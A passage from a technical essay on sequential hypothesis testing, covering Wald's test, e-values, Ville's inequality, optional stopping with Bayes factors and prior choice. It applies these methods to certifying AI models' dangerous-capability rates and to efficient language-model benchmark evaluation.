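| 500 | 13 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 36 |

If a model never succeeds, the test certifies it after 95 trials. On average, the test takes about 225 trials if the true success rate is 2% and about 180 if it is 5%. A test that analyzes the results only once, at the end, needs about 400 trials for the same error rates.

The test compares two single values, so there is no diffuse prior to tilt the result towards H0 as the sample grows. But the error rates hold only if the true rate is one of the two values the evaluator named. With 30 successes in 1,000 trials, the data favour 2% over 5% by 14 to 1, because 3% is closer to 2% than to 5% by this measure. If the true rate is 3%, the test ends in certification about two-thirds of the time.

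Mayo raises the familiar objection that comparing only two hypotheses leaves out most of the possibilities. In Wald's test, the evaluator should therefore set H1 at the lowest rate she would be unwilling to miss. If that rate is 3%, she will need many more trials.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Wald's evaluator fixes her stopping rule before she starts, but many researchers do not. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. A more recent school, including Peter Grünwald, Aaditya Ramdas, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, looks for tests whose false-positive rate stays within its set limit whatever the reason for stopping. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains these tests through a betting game.

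A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each trial at odds that would be fair if H0 were true. If the success rate under H0 is 2%, she can buy a $1 ticket that pays one amount on a success and another on a failure. Neither payment can be negative, and 0.02 times the first plus 0.98 times the second can't exceed $1. After each trial she puts all her money into tickets for the next one. If H0 is true, she can't expect to make a profit with any betting strategy. If she becomes rich anyway, her wealth measures the strength of the evidence against H0.

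One ticket that meets the condition pays $2.50 on a success and 96.9 cents on a failure. These are the multipliers in Wald's test, so the wealth of a gambler who always buys this ticket equals BF10 for a rate of 5% against 2%. If the true rate is 5%, no other ticket makes the logarithm of her wealth grow faster on average.

An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if H0 is true. The gambler's wealth after a fixed number of trials is an e-value. An e-process is a sequence of e-values, one for each trial, whose value when testing stops is also an e-value, provided the decision to stop depends only on what has happened so far.

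The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the central result about such games in 1939. If H0 is true, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose she stops when she has at least $1/α or after N trials, whichever comes first. Her average wealth when she stops is at most $1, because stopping early can't turn a fair game into a profitable one. She has at least $1/α in the runs where she reached her target, and at least $0 in the others, so her average wealth is at least $1/α times the chance of reaching the target. Since that average is at most $1, the chance can't exceed α. This is true for every N, so it is also true with no limit on the number of trials.

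An evaluator who rejects H0 when the e-process reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, even if she checks after every trial and never planned when to stop. The true rate is usually a little lower because the e-process moves in jumps and tends to land above 20 instead of exactly on it. For the bet on 5% against 2%, the chance of ever reaching 20 if H0 is true is about 3.7%.

### Bayes factors as bets

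The gambler can use a prior to divide her dollar among assistants who each bet on a different rate. Their combined wealth is the average of their likelihood ratios, weighted by the prior, which equals BF10. Each assistant is playing a fair game, so the combined game is fair too. As Ramdas and colleagues explain, a Bayes factor against a single-valued null is therefore an e-process whatever prior H1 uses, as long as the evaluator fixes that prior in advance.

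The average of BF10 under H0 is the sum of each possible result's BF10 multiplied by its probability under H0. The probability under H0 cancels in each product, leaving the result's probability under H1, and these probabilities sum to 1. In the ten-trial example with a uniform prior, zero successes have a probability of 0.817 under H0 and a BF10 of 0.11, while two successes have a probability of 0.0153 and a BF10 of 5.9. Both products are 1/11, as are those for the other nine possible counts.

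This result weakens part of Mayo's case. She writes that a researcher who keeps sampling can always obtain strong Bayes factor evidence against a true H0. To support this, she compares H0 with whichever value fits the data best, which gives a BF10 of exp(z²/2). That comparison isn't legitimate, because the alternative must be fixed before seeing the data. With a prior fixed beforehand, BF10 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if H0 is true. Mayo accepts such a limit only when both hypotheses are single values, but it holds however broad the evaluator makes H1.

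Picking the largest of 40 e-values afterwards can still raise the false-positive rate, because the largest is not generally a valid e-value itself. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they come from the same data. An evaluator can average the e-values from all 40 tasks and apply the threshold of 20 to the result. If 39 of them were close to zero, the remaining task would need an e-value of about 800 to reach the threshold. Averaging controls the false-positive rate but makes a danger confined to one task harder to detect.

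A poor choice of prior makes the test slower without raising the false-positive rate. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the average wait to reach a threshold b is roughly ln b divided by the average growth of ln BF10 per trial. If the prior puts all its weight on 5% and the true rate is 5%, reaching 20 takes 2.996/0.0163, or about 184 trials. If the true rate is 3%, the Bayes factor under the same prior tends to shrink and may never reach 20. If the observed rate stays at 3%, a uniform prior from 0 to 1 takes about 3,600 trials, and a uniform prior from 2% to 4% takes about 1,650. With any of these three priors, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5% if the true rate is 2%.

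### When the null hypothesis covers many rates

The guarantee can fail when H0 is a range, such as "the rate is at most 2%". The evaluator then needs a prior under H0 as well. Suppose she uses a uniform prior from 0 to 2% for H0 and one from 2% to 100% for H1. On the first trial, the chance of a success is 1% under H0 and 51% under H1, so a success gives a BF10 of 51 and a failure gives 0.495. If the true rate is 1%, BF10 averages 1. But if the true rate is 2%, the average is 0.02 × 51 + 0.98 × 0.495, or about 1.5, so the gambler profits on average even though H0 is true. With unlimited trials at a true rate of 2%, BF10 is certain to pass 20 eventually, because the observed rate will at some point rise far enough above 2% by chance.

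As Polson and colleagues point out, a Bayes factor is always an e-value if the true rate is drawn at random from the prior under H0, but this guarantee is weaker than one that holds for each rate separately. To get the stronger guarantee, an evaluator can divide by the highest likelihood that any rate in H0 gives the data, instead of the average. This is the same as betting separately against every rate in H0 and reporting the worst result. If H0 is "at most 2%", it is easier to test against 2% itself and bet only on higher rates. This works because such a bet does even worse on average if the true rate is below 2%.

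Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) proved in *Safe Testing* that useful e-values exist for very general null hypotheses, and that the ones that grow fastest are Bayes factors with special priors. *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025) explains that, for these Bayes factors, the analyst can choose the prior under H1 freely, but that choice then determines the prior under H0. *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"* (2024) objects from a Bayesian standpoint that when testers multiply e-values from successive tests, only the first is a coherent Bayes factor. The product still controls false positives, but the evaluator can't use it to update her prior odds.

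### Evaluations of language models

Researchers used these tools in several language model evaluations in 2026. In most of them, they estimated a score with a confidence sequence instead of testing a single null value. The evaluator runs a separate bet against every possible score and keeps the scores for which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 1/α. With α at 5%, there is a 95% chance that the true score stays in the resulting interval through every look at the data.

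*CELEUS* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to cut the number of answers that need grading. A small "surrogate" model helps predict how the target model will score on each question in a large pool. The evaluator then grades a few answers at a time, favouring questions where the prediction seems likely to be wrong, and uses the grades to correct the predicted average. Each correction accounts for how likely that question was to be picked, so the uneven selection doesn't bias the bets. Grading stops when the interval is 5 percentage points wide.

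The experiments used six pairs of models, with surrogates of 7 or 8 billion parameters and much larger targets such as Llama-3-70B. The table gives the median number of graded answers. The basic method also uses e-processes but selects questions at random and has no surrogate.

| Benchmark | Questions in pool | Basic e-process | *CELEUS* without surrogate | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
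| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method reduced grading by 54% to 62%, and well over half of that reduction remained without the surrogate. The method doesn't reduce the work of running the target model, which has to answer every question in the pool before grading starts.

In a separate simulation, the final intervals from *CELEUS* missed the true score 2.1% of the time, against a permitted 5%. Those from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1% of the time. Cer-Eval groups the questions using the same results that it then uses to calculate the interval, and the simulation was designed to expose this weakness. The simulation therefore shows that the weakness is real, but not how often it would matter on an ordinary benchmark.

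In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) predict a new model's answers from the records of earlier models on the same questions. They tested two kinds of bet on synthetic benchmarks of 500 questions, stopping at interval widths from 5 to 15 points. One uses a likelihood ratio based on the predictions. The other uses a corrected estimate of the average score, much as *CELEUS* does. When the new model differed a lot from the earlier ones, the intervals shrank more slowly, but the guarantee still held. Poor predictions hurt the likelihood-ratio bets more.

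Hsu and Shekhar also tried several ways of choosing the next question, and none was best in every case. Picking questions at random was often competitive with more elaborate rules. This is partly because a rule that rarely picks certain questions must weight them heavily when it does, and the gambler must then bet cautiously to avoid going bankrupt on one result.

Leaderboards need guarantees about many models at once. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) sets up a bet for each ordered pair of models. Five imaginary gamblers stake between 3% and 50% of their money on the first model outscoring the second on the next question, and their average wealth measures the evidence that the first is better. Any ordering of all the models contradicts some of these pairwise claims. The method rejects an ordering once the average wealth behind the claims it contradicts reaches 1/α, and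 reports only what is true in every remaining ordering.

The first simulation tested six equally good models on 2,000 questions and checked their ranking 200 times along the way. Standard methods, designed for a single check and a 5% error rate, made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs. The betting method did so in 1.6%. With only one planned check, the standard methods erred in fewer than 4% of runs, so the repeated checks caused their high error rates.

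Khosravi and Huo then replayed the results of 395 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, taking the questions in random order. On MMLU, they determined whether each of the 395 models belonged in the top three with 6.2% of the full evaluation, because they could stop testing most of the weak models early. Doing the same for only the twenty best models took 31%. Close competitors were hard to separate. Halfway through MMLU, the method had confirmed 86% of the true pairwise differences among all 395 models but only 50% of those among the top twenty. On ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, it had confirmed none of the differences among the top twenty by halfway, but 82% by the end.

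### What the guarantee costs

An evaluator who looks at the results only once, at a sample size she chose in advance, doesn't need protection against repeated looks. A Bayes factor threshold still holds her to the stricter standard that provides it. For normal data, even with the prior width best suited to the planned sample size, BF10 reaches 20 only when z is at least 3.03, while an ordinary test at the 5% level needs 1.96. The matching interval is 55% wider than the ordinary one, and making it as narrow takes about 2.4 times as many trials.

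Real evaluations show a similar increase in sample size. An ordinary 95% interval 5 points wide takes at most about 1,540 randomly chosen questions, while *CELEUS* needed at least 3,156 graded answers. Part of the difference comes from widening the interval to allow for the question pool being only a sample of the questions someone could ask. This allowance depends on the pool's size, so grading more answers doesn't reduce it. At the settings used in the experiments, it takes up the whole 5 points if the pool has fewer than about 3,500 questions, and many tests of dangerous capabilities are far smaller.

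The disadvantage is smaller for rankings. At a planned look halfway through the benchmark, Khosravi and Huo's method confirmed at least as many differences as the best standard method on five of the six benchmarks and trailed by four percentage points on the sixth. At earlier planned looks, the standard methods confirmed more. The betting method's error rates are very low, which suggests it leaves much of its 5% allowance unused.

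Brannath and Fischer (2026) explain in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that an evaluator who uses the whole allowance can't continue if someone later finds the budget for more trials. An ordinary 5% test amounts to a $1 bet that pays $20 if the test rejects H0 and nothing otherwise. If H0 is true, the average payment is exactly $1, so the bet is fair and uses the whole allowance. But a gambler who loses has no money left to bet on further trials. Brannath and Fischer show that the adaptive designs used in clinical trials, which let investigators change the sample size midway, are mathematically equivalent to tests based on e-values. Designers of clinical trials usually try to use the full allowance, while users of e-values keep some back so that they can continue.

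Someone still has to choose α, and Polson and colleagues note that Ville's inequality can't replace calculating a threshold from prior odds and losses. But the inequality does limit the false positive rate at every threshold, and an outsider can check that limit without accepting the evaluator's prior.

The method also has no built-in way to accept H0. Brannath and Fischer describe the e-value version of Wald's test as the original without its lower boundary, so the evaluator either rejects H0 or keeps testing. A gambler's losses are poor evidence for H0 because she could also lose money by betting badly. With a uniform prior, she bets on the first trial as if success and failure were equally likely, so one failure costs her almost half her money. After ten failures she has 11 cents of her original dollar left. The inverse of that fraction is a BF01 of 9.0, so an evaluator with a cut-off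 of 3 would certify the model. Ville's inequality does not limit how often such a certificate is wrong. An evaluator who wants that limit has to restore Wald's lower boundary or make "the rate is too high" the null hypothesis and bet against it.

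## Whether a threshold can be trusted when testers stop early

Optional stopping means using results as they arrive to decide when to stop testing. It makes ordinary significance tests reject true null hypotheses too often. If a researcher tests repeatedly at the 5% level and stops at the first significant result, the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis is 14% with five tests and 32% with fifty, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. Sanborn and Hills give these figures in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* (2013).

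Many Bayesians think stopping early does not invalidate their tests. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that it is fine to collect data "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience". Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, defended that view against Sanborn and Hills and other critics. In reply, de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, and Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, accept his results but argue that they protect a tester only if the prior and the hypotheses meet certain conditions. The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about what a Bayes factor ought to guarantee.

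### Rouder's simulations

Suppose an evaluator starts from even odds and ends a test at 3.5 to 1 in favour of H0. Rouder's criterion is that H0 should be true 3.5 times as often as H1 among tests that end at those odds. De Heide and Grünwald call this property calibration. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain.

In Rouder's first simulation, H0 was an effect of zero and H1 an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. He ran 20,000 ten-observation experiments under each hypothesis. Posterior odds close to 3.5 to 1 for H0 occurred 3,072 times when H0 was true and 858 times when H1 was true, a ratio of 3.6. He then let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until it had 25 observations. About 58% of the experiments reached 10 to 1. The odds now clustered around the two thresholds, but the ratio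 of counts under H0 and H1 still matched the stated odds to within simulation error.

The match held when H1 covered a range of effects and Rouder drew a new effect from its prior for each experiment. It also held when he stopped on p-values instead of odds, although the significance test then rejected a true null hypothesis in 11.5% of experiments. Tendeiro, Kiers and van Ravenzwaaij (2021), in *Worked-out examples of the adequacy of Bayesian optional stopping*, replaced the simulations with exact formulas for a fixed sample and for one further step of sampling, and reached the same conclusion. They interpreted the question as Rouder did and acknowledged that there are other interpretations.

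Rouder thinks the critics are mistaken to fix a hypothetical truth and ask how often the Bayes factor would mislead someone, because a researcher knows only the data. One of his examples, modelled on Sanborn and Hills, compares an effect of +0.2 with an effect of −0.2 when the real effect is zero. If a researcher stops only at 10 to 1 for the positive effect, or at 80 observations, she reaches 10 to 1 for the positive effect twice as often as for the negative one. With no limit on observations, she would always reach 10 to 1 for the positive effect eventually. Rouder replies that both hypotheses are badly wrong here, so the odds are no use to her anyway. That is fair for his example, but it is less reassuring for an evaluator who tests 2% against 5%, because the model's true rate may well be neither.

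### Three claims about stopping rules

Hendriksen and colleagues found that writers mean different things when they say Bayes factors "handle" optional stopping, and they proved a version of each claim.

The Bayes factor doesn't depend on the stopping rule. The results determine whether the rule stops testing at that point, so given those results, the probability of stopping is 1 under both hypotheses and cancels out of the ratio.

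A Bayes factor stays calibrated whichever rule testers use to decide when to stop. Each sequence of results that ends the test with a BF10 of exactly c is c times as probable under H1 as under H0. Summing the probabilities of all these sequences under each hypothesis preserves that ratio, so ending with a BF10 of c is also c times as probable under H1.

The remaining claim is that Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false rejection when H0 is a single value, for example to 5% with a threshold of 20. Pawel and Held point out that rules based on a posterior tail probability, such as the probability that an effect is above zero, lack this protection. With those rules, a false rejection becomes almost certain if testers look at the data enough times.

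All three claims require a prior that the evaluator fixes in advance and that doesn't depend on the stopping rule. If H0 covers a range of values, the limit on false rejections holds only on average over H0's prior. Some quantities that both hypotheses leave open are an exception, such as the unknown standard deviation σ in a t-test. Jeffreys gave σ a prior proportional to 1/σ, which keeps the Bayes factor the same when all the data are multiplied by a constant. Hendriksen and colleagues proved that with this prior the limit holds for every value of σ, as long as rescaling the data doesn't affect the stopping rule. Stopping when the Bayes factor reaches 20 meets this condition, but stopping when the sum of the squared observations reaches 20 doesn't, because rescaling changes that sum.

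Success rates have no such symmetry, which matters when an evaluator compares two of them. Suppose H0 says that an old and a new model share one unknown rate, and H1 says that each has its own, with uniform priors on all the rates. After one trial of each model, BF10 is 1.5 if the results differ and 0.75 if they agree. If both models succeed half the time, H0 is true, yet BF10 averages 1.125. Someone betting against H0 would then profit on average, so the 5% limit no longer follows.

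### Priors that nobody believes

In his simulations with a range of effects, Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior he used to calculate the Bayes factor. De Heide and Grünwald object that few people who use standard priors believe that true effects follow them. One popular prior for the t-test is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. In their example, a new fertiliser is used on corn that normally grows to two metres, and this prior gives a more than one in twenty chance that the fertiliser adds at least six metres.

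They also asked several Bayesians about the Jeffreys prior for a success rate, the U-shaped curve that Ormerod and colleagues applied to the Princeton data. Anyone who believes this prior should accept a bet that pays 11 cents if the true rate is within one percentage point of 0 or 1 and costs a dollar if it is within one point of 50%. Most who were willing to use the prior for testing refused the bet.

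De Heide and Grünwald therefore ran a stricter check, repeating the t-test simulation with the true effect under H1 fixed at 0.3 standard deviations instead of drawn from the Cauchy prior. With ten observations per experiment, the stated odds were somewhat off. When they instead stopped each experiment once the odds reached 10 to 1 or at 25 observations, whichever came first, the stated odds at an early stop were well above the real ones. Other fixed effects of plausible size gave similar results. They conclude that early stopping makes a Bayes factor more sensitive to a poorly chosen prior, and the simulations support this, at least for small samples and the tests they tried.

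Some standard priors cause a deeper problem because they change with the design of the experiment. The Jeffreys rule gives the familiar U-shaped prior only when the number of trials is fixed in advance. If the tester plans to stop after three successes in a row, the rule gives an improper prior. An evaluator who decides when to stop during testing can't say which prior she should have used, so even the simplest of the three claims fails. The uniform prior avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

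*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees that roughly match the two sides of the debate over early stopping. "Coherence given the prior" means that the probabilities are consistent with one another if one accepts the model and the prior. "Anytime validity" means that an error rate stays within its limit however often someone checks the data. In the paper's simulation of two-group studies, with the data checked 100 times, a repeated 5% significance test gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for a test using e-values. A Bayes factor always provides coherence given the prior, but it provides anytime validity only for some errors.

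### Three trials without a success

In a test against a single baseline, the evaluator can limit the chance of a false rejection whenever she stops, because H0 specifies only one rate. Swapping the hypotheses in the same argument limits false acceptances too, but only on average over H1's prior. If she accepts H0 when BF01 reaches 3, the average chance of a false acceptance can't exceed one third, though the chance at a particular rate can be much higher.

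Suppose the baseline is 2%, H1 has a uniform prior from 0 to 1, and the evaluator stops as soon as BF01 reaches 3 or falls to 1/3. After one failure, BF01 is 2 × 0.98 = 1.96. After two, it is 3 × 0.98² = 2.88, just short of the threshold. After three, it is 4 × 0.98³ = 3.76, and she accepts H0. A success in any of the first three trials takes BF01 below 1/3, and she rejects H0. The test can therefore end in only four ways, with a success on the first, second or third trial, or with three failures.

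| Results in order | BF01 | Verdict | Chance at a 2% rate | Chance at a 10% rate | Average over the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.04 | Reject H0 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Failure, success | 0.12 | Reject H0 | 2.0% | 9.0% | 16.7% |
| Failure, failure, success | 0.23 | Reject H0 | 1.9% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Three failures | 3.76 | Accept H0 | 94.1% | 72.9% | 25.0% |

The test wrongly rejects 5.9% of models that still have the 2% rate, far below the limit of one third. The average chance of a false acceptance is 25%, also within its limit. But a model with a success rate of 10%, five times the baseline, passes with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. As in the ten-trial test, the average is much lower because the uniform prior includes many models with very high rates. Every model with a true rate below about 31% passes more than a third of the time.

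The difference also shows up in the average Bayes factor. After the first trial, BF01 is 1.96 for a failure and 0.04 for a success. Under the uniform prior the two results are equally likely, so BF01 averages 1, which favours neither hypothesis. If the true rate is 10%, it averages 0.9 × 1.96 + 0.1 × 0.04, or 1.77, which favours accepting H0.

Rouder's criterion holds exactly in this example. If 1,000 models had a rate of exactly 2% and another 1,000 had rates drawn from the uniform prior, about 941 of the first group and 250 of the second would pass. That ratio, 3.76, equals the Bayes factor. If every model in the second group instead had a rate of 10%, about 729 would pass and the ratio would be 1.3. An evaluator who reported odds of nearly 4 to 1 would then overstate the evidence almost threefold.

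This error occurs because three trials are enough to reach the threshold. Stopping early isn't the direct cause, since an evaluator who had planned exactly three trials and applied the same thresholds at the end would have reached the same verdict on every possible record. But an evaluator who watches the Bayes factor has a reason to stop at three, whereas one with a fixed plan would probably have chosen many more trials.

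### Kruschke's coin simulations

Kruschke also tried this rule on simulated coin flips, with the same prior and thresholds but with H0 at 50% heads. According to Kazin's summary, Kruschke used 1,000 sequences of up to 1,500 flips. The rule wrongly rejected H0 in just over 20% of sequences when the coin was fair, and wrongly accepted it in about 40% when the true rate of heads was 65%. Kazin accepts Rouder's point about interpretation but thinks these error rates are what matter in practice.

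More than half of the false rejections happen at the fourth flip. Four heads or four tails in a row give a BF01 of 5/16, just below 1/3, and a fair coin produces one or the other 12.5% of the time. The total false rejection rate is still within the theoretical limit of one third, but a threshold of 3 gives weak protection.

The rule can first accept H0 at the 14th flip, if exactly seven flips have landed heads. A coin that lands heads 65% of the time is still fairly likely to look even at that stage. An exact count of the sequences shows that nearly a fifth of such coins are accepted by the 15th flip and about a third by the 26th. The final figure, about 40%, can exceed the theoretical limit of one third because that limit applies to false acceptances averaged over all heads rates, not to the 65% rate in particular.

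The bias in the estimated rate that Kruschke warned about appeared whether the rule accepted or rejected H0. Kazin reports that it was larger than under a rule that stops when a credible interval is enough to accept or reject H0. When the rule rejects H0 after a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, the observed rate is 100%. The posterior mean under H1 is slightly closer to the truth at 83%, but the error is still large. When the rule accepts H0 at the 14th flip of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the observed rate is 50%. An evaluator who stops on a Bayes factor shouldn't report the observed rate as if she had fixed the number of trials in advance.

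### Later looks and higher thresholds

A minimum sample prevents verdicts based on a handful of trials, but it does little to detect small departures from H0. Suppose the evaluator first looks at the 100th trial and keeps the thresholds at 3 and 1/3. With a 2% baseline, she accepts H0 at that look if there are five successes or fewer. A model with a 10% rate now passes 6% of the time instead of 73%, but a model with a 5% rate still passes 62% of the time, and one with a 3% rate passes 92% of the time. With Kruschke's coins, an evaluator who first looked at the 100th flip would, at that look, reject a fair coin about 1% of the time and accept a 65% coin about 6% of the time.

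Changing the thresholds has more mixed effects. The two thresholds can differ, and Pawel and Held treat them as separate choices. The next table gives error rates for the 2% baseline when testers check the result after every trial, with no minimum sample.

| Accept H0 when BF01 reaches | Reject H0 when BF10 reaches | Fewest trials needed to accept | Rejects a 2% model | Accepts a 3% model | Accepts a 10% model |
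|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.9% | 91% | 73% |
| 10 | 3 | 12 | 8% | 86% | 34% |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 3% | 92% | 35% |

Raising the acceptance threshold from 3 to 10 roughly halves the chance that a 10% model passes, but that chance is still more than three times the 10% limit on the average. The rejection threshold hardly affects it, but does affect how often the evaluator raises a false alarm. An evaluator who fears a miss more than a false alarm therefore has good reason to demand stronger evidence for acceptance than for rejection. The loss-based cut-off that Polson and colleagues also derive doesn't protect her at any particular rate either, because it minimises the expected loss averaged over the prior.

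The tester also can't raise the acceptance threshold indefinitely, because BF01 for a record with no successes peaks at 18.6. At a threshold of 20, a model with one success in 53 trials can pass, but a model with no successes can't, however many trials it runs.

A minimum sample and a higher threshold can work well together. De Heide and Grünwald describe a large 2017 simulation study of the t-test by Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues. With at least 20 observations and thresholds of 7 in both directions, the test wrongly accepted H0 less than 4% of the time when the true effect was 0.3 standard deviations or more. It also needed considerably fewer observations on average than a standard t-test planned for the same error rates.

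These settings don't carry over to a rare event, though. With a 2% baseline, a uniform alternative, and the same minimum and thresholds, a model passes if it has no successes in 20 trials or one success in 23. A model with a 10% rate meets one of those conditions about 32% of the time, and may still pass later if it doesn't. An evaluator has to redo the calculation for her own baseline and prior.

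### What would settle the dispute

Evidence about the prior could help settle the matter, whereas more simulations like Rouder's can't, since his critics have already proved the same result in greater generality. An evaluator could apply her rule to many models and then run several thousand more trials on each. At even prior odds, about four in five of the models that passed with three failures should turn out to have a rate close to 2%. If far fewer do, the odds she reported were too favourable, and either the uniform prior or the even prior odds must be wrong. For a new kind of capability there may be no such evidence, and Rouder's guarantee then depends on a prior nobody has checked.

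A tester can also use Bayes factor design analysis to find the chance of acceptance at each true rate that worries her. She doesn't need a belief about how common each rate is. De Heide and Grünwald don't object to using a Bayes factor this way, with thresholds taken from a table of error rates such as Schönbrodt's, but they add that the final posterior odds can't be read in the usual Bayesian way if the prior was only a convenience. Rouder would probably answer that no tester knows the true rate, so error rates calculated for a chosen rate describe a situation she is never in. But she can work out how often her rule would accept a model she would regret releasing without knowing the true rate of the one she is testing.

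Hendriksen and colleagues suggest that the protection a test needs against errors should depend on its purpose. In exploratory work, it may be enough that the Bayes factor does not depend on the stopping rule and stays calibrated under the prior. When a test decides something like whether a drug goes on sale, they think most researchers would want error limits that hold whatever the truth is. Deciding whether to release a model with a possibly dangerous capability calls for the same limits, and a Bayes factor of 3.76 from three trials is far too little evidence for that decision.

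## Whether the choice of prior can be disciplined

A threshold on the Bayes factor can settle a dispute only if everyone accepts the same prior. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 1,000 trials and the baseline is 2%. The developer argues that an update that made the model worse would have made it much worse, so it spreads H1 evenly over rates from 5% to 15%. The evaluator has no opinion and uses 0 to 100%. The regulator worries about small increases and uses 2% to 4%. The table shows the Bayes factors for these three priors and for one from 3% to 5%, with 30 successes and with 20.

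| Uniform prior under H1 | BF01 with 30 successes | BF01 with 20 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 640 | 12 million |
| 0 to 100% | 8.1 | 90 |
| 3% to 5% | 0.29 | 54 |
| 2% to 4% | 0.17 | 3.2 |

With 30 successes and a cut-off of 3, the developer and the evaluator would certify the model but the regulator would not, even though all three did the arithmetic correctly. If the rule specifies a cut-off but no prior, whoever chooses the prior largely determines the verdict.

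### Priors from earlier results

The parties could base the prior on the developer's record. If none of its earlier updates more than doubled the success rate, that supports a range from 2% to 4%. A test using this prior would still detect a larger jump. With 100 successes in 1,000 trials, the Bayes factor would be overwhelmingly against the baseline, because even a rate of 4% predicts that result far better than 2% does. Setting the prior too high is more dangerous. The developer's prior gives 640 to 1 for the baseline because the observed rate of 3% is much closer to 2% than to anything between 5% and 15%.

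Ormerod and colleagues list the usual objections to informed priors: they are subjective, they may outweigh the current data, and they are impractical for statistical models with many unknowns. The last objection hardly applies to an evaluator of success rates, who has only one or two unknowns. But a prior based on a record of minor updates may be a poor guide to a model trained in a new way.

A pilot run avoids relying on other models. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 1995 that analysts use part of the data to build the prior and the rest to test the hypotheses. Suppose the first 200 trials contain 6 of the 30 successes. Starting from a uniform prior, the evaluator's posterior after the pilot is Beta(7, 195), which puts most of its probability between 1.4% and 6.4%. She uses this as the prior under H1 for the other 800 trials, which contain 24 successes, and BF01 comes to 0.38.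 (A short cut is to divide the Bayes factor for all 1,000 trials, 8.1, by the one for the pilot alone, 21.)

The pilot removes most of the bias from the uniform prior, but the Bayes factor now depends on how many of the successes happened to fall in the pilot. BF01 for the remaining trials would have been 0.20 if the pilot had contained four of the 30 successes, and 1.4 if it had contained eight. Later versions of the method average over many splits, which can require fitting the same model many times. The evaluator also has to fix the size of the pilot in advance, because otherwise she could try several sizes and keep the one that gave the result she preferred.

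### Default priors

With a default prior, none of the three parties chooses the prior. The most common default for comparing averages is a Cauchy distribution on the effect size, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of a single observation. With the usual scale of 0.707, half of the prior probability is on effects between -0.707 and 0.707 standard deviations. Everyone who uses this prior and scale gets the same Bayes factor from the same data.

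The default prior may still poorly describe the changes an evaluator cares about. At a success rate of 2%, a single trial has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so a rise to 3% is an effect of 0.07 standard deviations. The Cauchy prior assigns a probability of about 6% to effects of that size or smaller.

The scale of the prior is also a choice. Suppose 1,000 graded answers have an average 2.2 standard errors from the null value. BF01 is about 1.8 with a scale of 0.5, 2.5 with 0.707 and 3.5 with 1. Software packages offer scales in this range, but of these three, only a scale of 1 would lead to certification at a cut-off of 3. A regulator who wants a default prior to bind a developer therefore has to write the scale into the rule as well.

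### Priors with no weight at the null value

To speed up the slow growth of support for a true null hypothesis, the statisticians Valen Johnson and David Rossell proposed "non-local" priors in 2010. Their density falls to zero at the null value. One of them, the moment prior, multiplies a normal prior by the squared distance from the null value and rescales the result. For normal data, its Bayes factor is the one for the ordinary normal prior multiplied by

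A / (1 + z²(1 − 1/A))

where A is 1 + nτ²/σ², as before. When the average falls exactly on the null value, z is 0, so the normal prior gives a BF01 of √A and the moment prior gives A√A.

Suppose τ is 0.14σ, which puts the peaks of the moment prior at effects of 0.2 standard deviations. If the average stays exactly at the null value, reaching a BF01 of 10 takes 4,950 observations with the normal prior and 182 with the moment prior. Reaching 100 takes about 500,000 and about 1,030, respectively.

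The drawback is that small real effects look more like no effect. If the observed effect is 0.05 standard deviations after 1,000 observations, BF01 is 1.4 with the normal prior and 8.7 with the moment prior. The same happens with success rates. The uniform prior from 3% to 5% is non-local, since it gives no weight to rates near the 2% baseline. With 20 successes in 1,000 trials, BF01 is 54 with this prior and 3.2 with the prior from 2% to 4%. But with 25 successes, an observed rate of 2.5%, the values are 4.4 and 1.0, so an evaluator with a cut-off of 3 would certify the model only with the prior from 3% to 5%.

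Whether that is a mistake depends on whether a rate of 2.5% would be acceptable. With a non-local prior, the parties have to settle that question first, which seems to be an advantage. It is easier for them to discuss which increases would do harm than to discuss the shape of a prior.

### Tying the two widths together

Ormerod and colleagues designed their "cake priors" to remove a different fault, the unlimited growth of BF01 as the prior widens. The name comes from having one's cake (a diffuse prior) and eating it too (a sensible test). They let the prior widen under both hypotheses, at rates that depend on the number of unknown parameters under each hypothesis.

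In a test of an average, for example, H0 leaves only the standard deviation unknown, while H1 leaves both the average and the standard deviation unknown. The prior variances grow in proportion to a number h under H0 and to √h under H1. The factors of h in the two marginal likelihoods then cancel, and the analyst can make h as large as she likes. In the limit,

2 ln BF10 = λ − ν ln n

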